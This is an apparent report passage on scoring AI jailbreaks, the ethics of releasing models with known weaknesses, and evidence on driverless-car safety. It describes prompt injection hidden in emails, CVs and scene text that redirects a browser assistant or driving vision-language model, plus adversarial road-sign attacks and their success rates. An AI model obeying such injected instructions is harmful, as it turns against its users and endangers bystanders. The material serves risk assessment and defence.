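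| Ease of use | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0: a highly skilled person must steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Full marks: public, or as good as public | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

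The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the other two as likelihood, and adds them into a rating from low to critical. It also gives capability gain more influence than Anthropic's draft does. In the draft, a jailbreak needs only a small gain for the assessment to continue, and can then score points for being broad, easy and public. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A trick that helps attackers only slightly should therefore no longer get a high rating just because it is well known, while one that helps them enormously should keep a high rating even if it is hard to find.

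The top score for capability gain has changed too, and not clearly for the better. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model's output with a human expert's work, while the Forum compares it with what the same model could do without safeguards. If a jailbreak completely removes a weak model's safeguards, the model performs as well as it would without them, which suggests a 3. But it may do nothing that free tools can't, which suggests a 0. The Forum presumably intends a 0, since it treats a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools as outside the purpose of the scale. The final version should state this.

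The Forum also warns that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful. The score means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies and the usual ratings for software flaws.

### When other tools give the same help

Both scales rest on the baseline argument that a weakness matters little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so a jailbroken model that offers one adds little unless its attack is better.

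Blocking widely available help also hinders defenders. Anthropic reasons that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that someone can fix it. The company tries to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. This seems right as far as it goes, because if attackers can find a flaw with another model, stopping defenders from finding it helps only the attackers.

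The argument depends on the other tool giving the same help to the same people for the same skill, time and money. An attack that takes an expert a week is available to experts, but not to most people. Suppose 100 experts can already carry it out, and a jailbreak lets 10,000 amateurs do it a tenth as well. Total harm could then be eleven times what it was, even though no new kind of attack has appeared. Anthropic gives its highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, which could lead an assessor to underrate this case. But by Mitchell's account, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the skill, time or money that an attack requires. An assessor should take that criterion seriously, because there are far more amateurs than experts.

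An attack can also score zero for capability gain and still be dangerous, because the scales measure only what a jailbreak adds. Log4Shell scores zero today partly because defenders know about it and can detect it, so much of its danger has passed. The flood of traffic scores zero because attackers can easily buy one, so the danger is now common, and the victim's website still goes down.

This becomes a serious problem as models improve, because a scale that always compares a model with its newest rivals can't show how much total help attackers have gained. If each new model gives attackers 20% more help than the best existing tool, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers have about six times the help they started with. Tom's Hardware notes that a zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the stakes of misuse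 rise with every release.

Developers can also use each other's weak models as an excuse for their own. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that attackers can switch to another model when one refuses them. Suppose two equally capable models are both easy to jailbreak, and attackers use them to do a total of $10 million of harm a month. If only one developer fixes its model, the attackers switch to the other and the harm stays the same. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim that its own model's weakness adds no harm, even though fixing both models would prevent the full $10 million a month.

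The baseline argument is therefore good for predicting what one more release will do, but it is a poor way to decide who is responsible for the result. To guard against a rising baseline, a developer could score each jailbreak twice, against today's tools and against those from a fixed earlier date, say two years before. A low score against today's tools and a high one against the older tools would show that the jailbreak is dangerous but no longer unusual. The developer could then press its competitors to fix their models too, instead of citing them as an excuse.

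### Who assigns the score, and who is left out

Capability gain is the most important of the four scores and the easiest to dispute, because the assessor has to choose which other tools to compare. A developer whose model is under scrutiny has a reason to find that other tools do just as well. Anthropic argued this about Fable 5 before the scale existed in full. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that the company's own tests found several weaker models could reproduce what the jailbroken model had done. That finding may well be correct, but Anthropic had the most to gain from it.

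Resilient Cyber therefore calls for an independent body to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation that is developing a rival scoring system. The article's author helped to found that rival system, so he isn't neutral either. His objection is still valid, though, and the Forum's version doesn't answer it, because AI developers founded the Forum. Publishing the scores for each axis and the tools used for comparison would at least let outsiders repeat the assessment.

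The jailbreak scales estimate how easily attackers could find and use a technique, but they have no axis for evidence that attackers are using it. Experience with ordinary software flaws suggests that this omission matters. Resilient Cyber criticises CVSS because its basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected computer does. Security teams that went by severity alone spent effort on flaws that attackers ignored. They now have a second system for estimating the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days.

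The scales also don't consider what the fooled model has access to, such as a user's accounts or a company's servers. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as access to private data, and not by the technique alone. A developer can't know every system in which its customers will install a model, so each deployer has to finish the estimate for its own use. Resilient Cyber expects that most deployers won't, because most organisations never did so with CVSS.

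Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help someone carry out cyberattacks. Neither would rate the harm from prompt injections, such as the hidden command that costs the invented browser assistant's user $2,000 or the one that a job applicant's rival hid in a CV. Jailbreaks for fraud are at best borderline, since Anthropic excludes scams that involve no malware or other cyber element from the scope of its cyber filters.

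Pedestrians are missing too, and the baseline argument seems hard to extend to them. Anyone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can already steal the stop sign, which would mislead human drivers as well, but a thief has to visit every junction. A way of altering signs that fools every car with the same software could spread much faster. An assessor would also have to put a value on an injury, and neither scale measures how many people a fooled model might hurt, or how badly.

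The harm formula can include injuries if the developer is willing to count them in $h$, but it still adds everyone's losses together. So a dollar lost by a user who chose the assistant and read its warnings counts the same as a dollar lost by someone who had never heard of it.

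## Ethical standards for exposing people to a known weakness

Writers on the ethics of risk disagree about whether it is acceptable to add up everyone's losses without asking who bears them. Most of them were thinking of factories, medicines and traffic rather than attackers, but their standards apply to easily fooled models with some adjustment. Two cases show how the standards differ: a browser assistant that a hidden command can turn against its user, and a driverless car that an altered road sign can send through a junction while someone is crossing.

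### Benefit compared with the alternatives

The simplest standard permits a release if its expected benefits, added up over everyone, outweigh its expected harms. Each harm counts in proportion to its probability, no matter who suffers it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes this as the dominant approach in risk analysis.

Whether a release is justified depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose the hypothetical browser assistant saves its user 15 minutes a session, worth $6 at $24 an hour, and attackers take an average of $4 from her each session. She is $2 better off than if she did the work herself. But a version that can't make payments might save her 12 minutes, worth $4.80, while attackers take only $0.50, which leaves her $4.30 better off. The developer therefore can't justify the full version just by showing that it is better than no assistant.

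The realistic alternative to a self-driving car is a human driver. If the car prevents more ordinary crashes than attackers cause, there will be fewer crashes overall, which is a reason to release it, and pedestrians as a group may be safer too.

Hansson's main objection is that a gain for one person can justify almost any risk to another. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting the gas means 10. Hansson argues that a rational person may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one individual. But about nine more expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and many people would at least ask the repairman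 to go. In Hansson's other example, a polluting plant's profits benefit all of Sweden while its neighbours bear the whole health risk. The objection is more convincing there because no one's life depends on keeping that arrangement.

Expected totals are also a better guide to some harms than to others. Hansson accepts them for seat belts, because a country has so many road accidents that the yearly total stays close to the expected one. If an altered sign fooled every car with the same software, that would be a common-cause failure, in which many copies of a system fail at once because they share a weakness. A city might go years without such an attack and then have dozens of crashes in a week, so a long-run average would do little to help its residents prepare.

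### What a user can agree to and a bystander cannot

A person may accept a risk for herself that nobody else may impose on her. The user of the browser assistant can read the warnings, refuse the product, keep it logged out of her bank or stop using it. But her consent means little unless the developer tells her what an attacker could do with the access she grants. A developer who writes only that the assistant "may make mistakes" in the terms of service has not told her that a stranger's email could make it transfer money out of her account.

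She also has to be free to refuse, and an employee may not be if her manager requires her to use the assistant. She can consent only for herself, but her inbox holds messages from clients, relatives and perhaps a doctor, who never agreed to have their messages read by software that strangers can manipulate.

A pedestrian hasn't consented to anything by crossing the road. Asking her would not help much either, as van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. It is often impossible to identify everyone a new technology might affect. Even if a developer could identify and ask them all, a single refusal would block the technology, however large its benefits to everyone else. Hansson similarly argues that ordinary life would become "a society of stalemates" if you could veto my driving in your town and I could veto your coal fire.

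The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed a substitute for individual consent, in which a group representing people with similar interests and exposure consents on their behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would again give each member a veto, but he doubts that a majority decision still counts as consent. A town's vote to admit driverless cars may be a good reason to admit them, even though the residents who voted against them have not consented.

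Even the user's consent is open to objection, because nobody knows how often attackers will strike next year. Van de Poel raises this problem for new technologies in general. Part of the answer is that she can accept a loss of unknown probability if she knows how large it could be. If the developer limits the assistant's payments to $200 a month, or promises to refund whatever thieves take, she can judge the worst financial outcome for herself. The developer has no comparable way to limit what the pedestrian could lose.

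### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and he then asks when that right can be overridden. For the reasons above, it isn't enough that somebody gains more than the exposed person loses. But requiring her to benefit from the particular act that endangers her would be too strict. A stranger's drive across town puts her at risk without benefiting her, so this rule would prohibit ordinary driving.

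Drivers, however, accept the same risk from each other, and each benefits from being allowed to drive. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. A woman may live near one factory but use only the product of another, whose neighbours use the product of the factory near her. Such exchanges can still be unfair. In a society where one class leads a protected life and another does the dangerous work, the workers might be only slightly better off than if they lived outside society. Hansson therefore accepts a risk only if it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed.

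The browser assistant usually meets this standard, since the same person saves time and risks losing money. It could fail if experienced users got nearly all the benefit and people who can't recognise a suspicious page suffered nearly all the thefts. Refunding victims out of everyone's subscription fees would make the arrangement fairer.

The car must bring the pedestrian some advantage even if she never rides in one, such as fewer ordinary crashes on the streets she uses. If the developer tests early versions in a poor district and sells the improved car in a rich one, the poor district's residents take the risk and other people get most of the benefit. Hansson's standard rules this out even when the total benefit outweighs the total risk.

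The weak point of the proposal is the word "system". If the word is read broadly enough, nearly everyone benefits from the system, and a developer could tell the pedestrian that she profits from modern technology, including the developer's cars. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and admits that it needs more detail. But it requires the developer to justify exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith, while the total-benefit rule only requires justifying the risk in general. That seems to exclude risks the system could do without. If checking each sign against a stored map would defeat the attack at little cost, Ms. Smith gains nothing from leaving the check out, and the general benefits of technology don't justify the omission.

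Hansson adds that a person's right not to be exposed to risk still exists when it is overridden. The developer may be allowed to expose them to the risk and still owe them something, such as help and compensation if they are hurt.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

A developer often can't say how likely an attack is. Sachs (2011) argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that regulators should by default restrict products that pose a serious threat, even when the science is uncertain, until whoever wants to sell them shows that the risk is acceptable. Under this rule, the developer of an easily fooled model would have to produce evidence about attacks before release, rather than leave the risk to be discovered when attacks harm the public.

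Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Long trials of a new medicine protect patients from a bad drug but delay a good one for patients who need it now. Keeping driverless cars off the road likewise leaves the driving to people, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. A principle that forbids every serious risk therefore forbids both releasing the cars and holding them back.

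Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which say only that uncertainty doesn't justify doing nothing. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. As reports of attacks come in, a developer could follow the same steps.

Sachs replies that the default can be milder than a ban, such as a partial prohibition, a limit on where people may use the product, or a warning, and that the seller can lift it by proving its case. American drug approval already works this way. He also warns that requiring regulators to quantify every trade-off can itself paralyse them. The American chemicals law of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to weigh the costs and benefits of a range of possible restrictions, and Sachs writes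 that as of 2011 the agency had been unable to remove even asbestos from the market.

It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof, because the developer has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests. But that proof has to account for the people whom delay would harm. If a browser assistant is delayed until it is safer, people have to do some more typing. If a self-driving car is delayed, more people may die, provided the car already crashes less often than human drivers do. The case for waiting can therefore be stronger for the assistant, even though the car's failures are much worse.

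Sometimes the estimates are good enough to make a decision without knowing the true loss. Sunstein's later paper, *‘We simply do not know’*, recommends checking whether one option is best across the whole range of plausible outcomes. The highest estimate of users' losses from the invented assistant is $40 million a month. If it saves them more than $40 million worth of time a month, the total favours release.

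When even the range is unknown, some philosophers recommend choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls set conditions for using this rule: nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about what she gives up. Sunstein objects that real decisions seldom meet the last condition, and that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also sacrifice large gains in health, safety and income. The rule may still suit single abilities better than whole models. The public loses almost nothing if a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but might lose a great deal if every driverless car were kept off the road forever.

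### Release as an experiment

People learn much of what a new technology does only after its release, when it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel therefore treats the release of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society, and adapts the ethics of medical research to it. Of his sixteen conditions, those most relevant to a known weakness apply to the two cases as follows.

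| Condition | Browser assistant | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the risk | Block payments and keep it out of bank accounts | Limit its speed and the roads it may use |
| Scale up gradually | Admit users in stages | Add streets and cities in stages |
| Be able to stop | Switch the assistant off remotely | Bring every car to a safe halt and withdraw the fleet |
| Inform the people exposed | Explain hidden commands before the user grants access | Tell residents, many of whom won't notice |
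| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Least important when the user alone bears the loss | A city or national authority decides |
| Let people withdraw | The user uninstalls it | A pedestrian would have to avoid the streets |
| Reverse the harm or compensate for it | Refund the stolen money | Pay for injuries; nothing reverses a death |

Van de Poel thinks individual consent is impossible to obtain, so he replaces it with democratic approval. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own convenience, he adds that those exposed should have a say in how the experiment runs and be able to leave it, that vulnerable people need extra protection, and that hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed. The pedestrian can't realistically leave, so the other conditions have to protect her, and it is more serious if the developer neglects them.

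A developer could excuse a careless release by calling it an experiment. Van de Poel's framework deals mainly with unforeseen harms, and the developer of an easily fooled model has foreseen the harm from attacks. But one of his conditions requires the developer to first use every other reasonable means of learning about the risks. If hired testers could find an attack in a laboratory, the developer has no excuse for letting the public find it. An experiment on the public can be justified only for questions that can't be answered in a laboratory, such as how many people will attack the model and what they will target.

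Gradual scaling is a poor way to answer even those questions, because thieves tend to ignore a product with few users. A developer can learn about ordinary faults from a small trial, but has to pay people to attack the product during it to learn about attacks.

Another difficulty is whether the developer can stop the experiment. Kroes writes in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that if a release is a genuine experiment, it should be possible in principle to end it. According to the *Editors' Overview* of the journal issue containing his article, he also argues that "control" loses its standard meaning outside a laboratory. A developer can switch off an assistant that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. Releasing an open-weight model is therefore not a genuine experiment by Kroes's test.

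Van de Poel says his conditions are duties that a strong enough reason can override, not a checklist. This flexibility is sensible but easy to abuse, because a developer in a hurry can usually find a reason to override a condition. It helps if somebody outside the company judges whether that reason is good enough.

### Whether the attacker's guilt clears the developer

A developer might accept all these standards for accidents but argue that responsibility for an attack passes to the attacker, who freely chose to do wrong after the model's release. On this view, the developer is no more guilty than a shop that sells a kitchen knife later used in a stabbing.

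The usual reply is that the developer could foresee the attack. Suppose a hotel knows that any guest's key card opens every room, but keeps taking bookings without telling anyone. If a burglar then empties a room, he is fully guilty of the theft, but the hotel is still to blame for exposing its guest to it. Hotels have locks because of burglars, so the hotel can't treat a burglary as an extraordinary event.

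How far a developer can excuse itself by blaming the attacker depends on the attack. The excuse is stronger when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get help he could have found elsewhere, since the developer's position is then like that of a shop that sold a knife later used in a crime. It is weaker for prompt injection, because the user trusted the assistant with her accounts and its weakness gave the attacker access to them. It is also weak when a self-driving car is fooled into hitting a pedestrian, because she never chose to rely on the system and the developer exposed her to a danger that any passer-by could trigger.

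Developers are more blameworthy if they know about the weakness beforehand. Hansson leaves open whether a person can be said to risk an outcome if she had no way of knowing she would contribute to it. Developers who have published warnings about prompt injection can't claim such ignorance. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, notes that Ford sold its Pinto even though the car routinely failed rear-end collision tests. The failed tests make that decision much harder to defend than if the fault had emerged only after years on the road, when Ford might have seemed unlucky or, at worst, careless.

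However, a developer's knowledge of a weakness can be general or specific. A developer who knows only that attackers can fool any model has a reason to limit what its own model can access, but hardly a reason to withdraw it. But if it knows that a particular sticker makes its car run through a junction, it has almost no excuse for sending the car there before fixing the fault. Being unable to predict the exact attack is no defence. Ethics Unwrapped quotes the philosophers Lauwaert and Oimann, who argue that developers of AI must think more carefully about undesirable effects than other designers do, partly because AI's decisions are often impossible to predict.

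Developers should be blamed for ignoring weaknesses that reasonable tests would have revealed, as well as those they knew about, whatever the courts decide about liability. Otherwise, they could avoid blame by not testing. Sachs supports shifting the burden of proof for a similar reason, because a firm that must show its product is safe has an incentive to find out whether it is. A developer who looks for weaknesses and then restricts the product deserves less blame than one who deliberately avoids looking, even if attackers do the same damage to both.

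### The less careful rival

Developers sometimes argue that if they hold back, a less careful rival will release a worse model. This can be true. Let $H$ be the monthly harm from the careful developer's model, $R$ the harm if all its users had the rival's model instead, and $q$ the share of them who would switch if it held back. If the rival releases in any case, and the remaining users would do without, the careful release adds

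$$H - qR$$

Suppose the careful release would cause $5 million of harm a month ($H$) and the rival's model would cause $20 million ($R$) if every user switched to it. If every user would otherwise switch, the careful release prevents $15 million of harm a month. If a quarter would switch, it makes no difference, and if only a tenth would, it adds $3 million of harm. A developer who relies on this argument therefore needs evidence about what its users would do, but developers rarely offer any.

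A developer that justifies deployment by pointing to more dangerous competitors must also be more careful than they are. Every company can believe this of itself, but published tests now make the claim easier to check. For example, after FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI could not have said that it was protecting users from less safe models made by Anthropic or OpenAI. Ford was competing with Japanese importers and other American carmakers when it sold the Pinto, but to use this argument it would have had to show that their cars were even more dangerous.

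The argument that waiting protects nobody because a competitor will release anyway fails when every developer relies on it. Suppose two developers have equally weak models, and each needs three months to fix its own. If either releases now, all the users go to whoever has released, and attackers do $10 million of harm a month until the fix arrives. Each developer expects the other to release, concludes that waiting would protect nobody, and releases. This causes $30 million of harm, which they could have avoided by both waiting. Each correctly predicted the other's release, but only because the other had made the same prediction.

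A developer who sincerely believes its rivals leave it no choice but to deploy should welcome a way to wait. It could say publicly that it will wait if its rivals do, and support a rule that binds them all. If it lobbies against such a rule while citing its rivals, its excuse is hard to take seriously. A promise alone may not last. Ethics Unwrapped reports that many American AI companies voluntarily assured the government in 2023 that they would take precautions, and that these assurances had largely disappeared by 2025, especially after the Chinese model DeepSeek appeared.

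Even when a careful developer is right that its self-driving car would take the place of a worse one, this shows only that the release lowers total harm. Hansson insists that it also matters who takes a risk and who imposes it on whom. If the car hits a pedestrian, the developer put her at risk, and it owes her no less because a worse car might have hit her instead.

### When people benefit from being able to fool a model

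Some people who attack a model have good reasons. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers a government that uses face recognition against peaceful protesters. A protester who disguises her face so that the model can't recognise her is attacking it in the technical sense, and the model can't distinguish her from a bank robber in a mask.

Albert and colleagues give other examples of how attacking a machine-learning system can help the people it affects. A photographer may want to alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software can't automatically identify the people in them. An attack that reveals whether a face-recognition company holds someone's picture may help that person decide whether they can sue. When a lender keeps its credit model secret, extracting information from the model may be one of the only ways to find out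 whether it relies on race or sex. A developer who makes these systems harder to attack also makes them harder to escape or investigate. In 2019 the American defence research agency DARPA called for machine learning that is "incapable of being deceived", and Albert and colleagues ask who would be doing the deceiving.

Albert and colleagues also describe how defences can lead to heavier surveillance. In their scenario, protesters wear masks, so the state improves its software to see past them. The protesters then wear patterned clothing that confuses the model, and the state hardens the model against it. When the protesters switch to specially printed glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues concede that this may sound far-fetched, but it shows why a successful evasion doesn't necessarily leave people less watched.

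A weakness that helps protesters evade face recognition also helps robbers evade it. An attacker can also hurt an innocent person by making the system mistake him for that person. To some extent, a developer can protect people from false accusations without making it harder for them to hide, because a system that requires a closer match before naming anyone is harder to use for impersonation and easier to evade.

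A bug is also a poor safeguard for civil liberties, since the next update may remove it. If the government has no business tracking the protesters, it would be better if nobody supplied the system. But where the system is already in use, the bug may be the only protection they have. The value of robustness therefore depends on whether the use is legitimate. Travellers at a passport gate generally benefit from a system that strangers can't fool. The protesters get no advantage from the system, so it fails Hansson's standard however well it works, and making it harder to fool only makes things worse.

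Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors turn away customers with poor human-rights records and refuse to harden systems against people who are resisting abuse. They also suggest building in features that record how customers use a system and what attacks it faces. Recording attacks could backfire if the police receive the records, which may serve as a list of people who tried to avoid being identified. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping governments from abusing spyware, so these recommendations may not stop the abuse of face recognition either.

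### Where the standards agree and where they part

All of the standards count against leaving an inexpensive, effective safeguard out of a product that people need protection from. The omission lowers the total benefit, adds a risk that an informed user would have no reason to accept, gives pedestrians nothing in exchange for the risk they bear, and leaves a danger uncontained. But none of the standards gives much reason to hold back a plant-identification app, because its users chose it and nobody gains by attacking it.

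The standards diverge when the loss falls on someone other than the person who benefits. Suppose driverless cars prevent ten deaths a year from ordinary accidents in a city, and attackers use them to kill two people. The total favours release. For Hansson, it also matters who those people are. If any resident might have been among the ten or the two, each resident is safer, and the exchange looks fair. If the ten are all passengers and the two are pedestrians whom ordinary traffic would have spared, the pedestrians bear a risk for other people's safety. Van de Poel would also ask whether the city approved the cars and can still stop them, while Sachs would require the developer to prove that the cars prevent the ten deaths before exposing anyone to the risk of attack.

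Someone who hates a task or enjoys the novelty may choose an easily fooled assistant that saves her five minutes of work worth $2 a session, even with an expected loss of $4 a session to theft. Judged by money and time alone, the assistant does her more harm than good. A defender of consent would still let her use it, provided that she understands the risk and the stolen money is her own.

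## Weighing early release in driving and medicine

In driving and medicine, waiting for a better model can lead to deaths. A model in either field may do better than people in ordinary use and still fail when someone tries to fool it. Researchers have estimated the harm from waiting in much more detail for driving than for medicine.

### What waiting for a better car costs

The best-known estimate of the lives early release could save comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven in America after 40 years. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040,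 when they are nearly perfect, and they reach 80% of miles faster, in 30 years. By 2070, the early release saves 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000, a difference of about 520,000.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where those lives come from. If $D$ is the number of people who would die on the roads in a year without self-driving cars, $m$ the share of miles these cars drive, and $s$ how much safer they are than human drivers, then

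$$\text{lives saved in the year} \approx D \times m \times s$$

Suppose $D$ is 40,000, roughly the present American figure. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800. The early cars save few people themselves. Releasing them early saves lives mainly because good cars reach 80% of miles in 2060 instead of 2070. If the early cars never improved, most of the benefit would disappear.

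In most of the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves ran, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the near term, and waiting never saved more in the long run. But in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that the user, not the model, supplies guesses about how fast the cars will improve and how fast people will buy them. The user also supplies guesses about traffic growth, the safety of ordinary cars and whether owners can upgrade older self-driving cars. The inputs don't include the chance of an attack on the fleet, and RAND lists cybersecurity as a separate issue for policymakers to settle.

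This omission matters because part of the case for early release is that cars learn from driving. Cars can learn to handle rain and unusual junctions by driving more miles, but few people in ordinary traffic try to fool them. A fleet could therefore become ten times safer in normal use without becoming any harder to attack.

Kalra thought the right time to start selling self-driving cars was probably somewhere between when they became slightly better than human drivers and when they were nearly perfect, because a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND also cites studies showing that people have little tolerance for machines' mistakes. Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company at the time; RAND says this did not influence the work, which was peer-reviewed.

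Later events support her worry. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recall two crashes that damaged public confidence and ended driverless programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The researchers point out that such crashes may not represent the cars' overall record. The public evidently judges driverless cars by more than their crash rate, and a developer that meets the 10% threshold may still lose permission to operate.

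### What the crash records show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a safety record far better than the 10% improvement in RAND's first scenario. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had over that distance. They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types.

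Waymo researchers led that work, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh and colleagues published one through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, as a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

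The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Teoh and colleagues also had to judge from written accounts whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better.

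Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93.

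This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in ordinary use, on the streets where they have driven. It doesn't show much about other companies' cars. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that by December 2025 only one company, Waymo, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. All five authors work at Waymo, but Teoh and colleagues also found too little data from other companies and had to leave them out of their comparison of crash rates.

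Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, there would be about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles on average. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that it could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate a car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. A developer therefore can't fully demonstrate a car's safety with test drives before release.

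### Road signs that fool cars

None of these comparisons tests what happens when somebody alters a traffic sign. Researchers had already used altered signs to fool research models when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. But a demonstration on one car doesn't show how many others would fail.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and tried three published attacks meant to keep a car from recognising a sign, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tested 30 combinations of attack version, car and sign, three times each.

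The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred the attacks from one research model to another. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

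The attackers had no access to the cars' models, so they designed each attack against a public model and hoped it would also work on the car, which it usually didn't. Wang and colleagues found that the attacks may also have failed because of how the cars store signs. Three of the four cars needed to detect a sign for only a second, and then kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign most of the time may therefore achieve nothing.

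Suppose a car gets $n$ chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack fools it on each chance with independent probability $q$. The attacker hides a real sign only by succeeding every time, but makes the car accept a false sign by succeeding once:

$$\text{hiding a sign: } q^n \qquad\qquad \text{showing a false one: } 1-(1-q)^n$$

If a car remembers every sign it detects and has ten chances to detect one, an attacker with a 90% success rate on each chance hides the sign only 35% of the time. At a 50% success rate, he hides it about once in a thousand tries, but makes the car accept a false sign 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated that some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% would hide a sign from a car with such a memory at most 6.6% of the time, even if the attacker knew everything about the model.

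Memory for signs can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted all six versions of the attacks that the researchers tried, while the car that failed had it. The memory may also make a car easier to fool with a false stop sign, which could cause sudden braking. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the four cars.

Their results are reassuring about people who copy a published attack, but less reassuring about a skilled team that buys the car and practises on it. Three failed attempts with any one combination are also weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The researchers drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park, and every car had a human driver who could see the sign. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to correct the mistake, although it may have other ways to recognise a junction.

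### Cars that can read instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), these models can explain their decisions in words and show promise in unexpected situations. But a model that can read may also treat what it reads as an instruction, which makes prompt injection possible on the road.

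*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks that used text placed in real scenes. The models had to choose between movements such as stopping and turning, and the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. A commercial car might fail less often, because it may have other systems that can overrule the model. Still, the result suggests that replacing an older sign reader with a vision-language model could bring back a weakness that Wang and colleagues rarely managed to exploit.

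An attacker might also reach the model without going near the road. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted a short hostile instruction into the text that driving models received, and found that it could override what the cameras showed and make the models' behaviour collapse completely. The paper suggests that such text could arrive through a compromised cloud service or navigation app. An attacker would first have to break into one of these, a step the simulation skipped, but might then reach thousands of cars at once.

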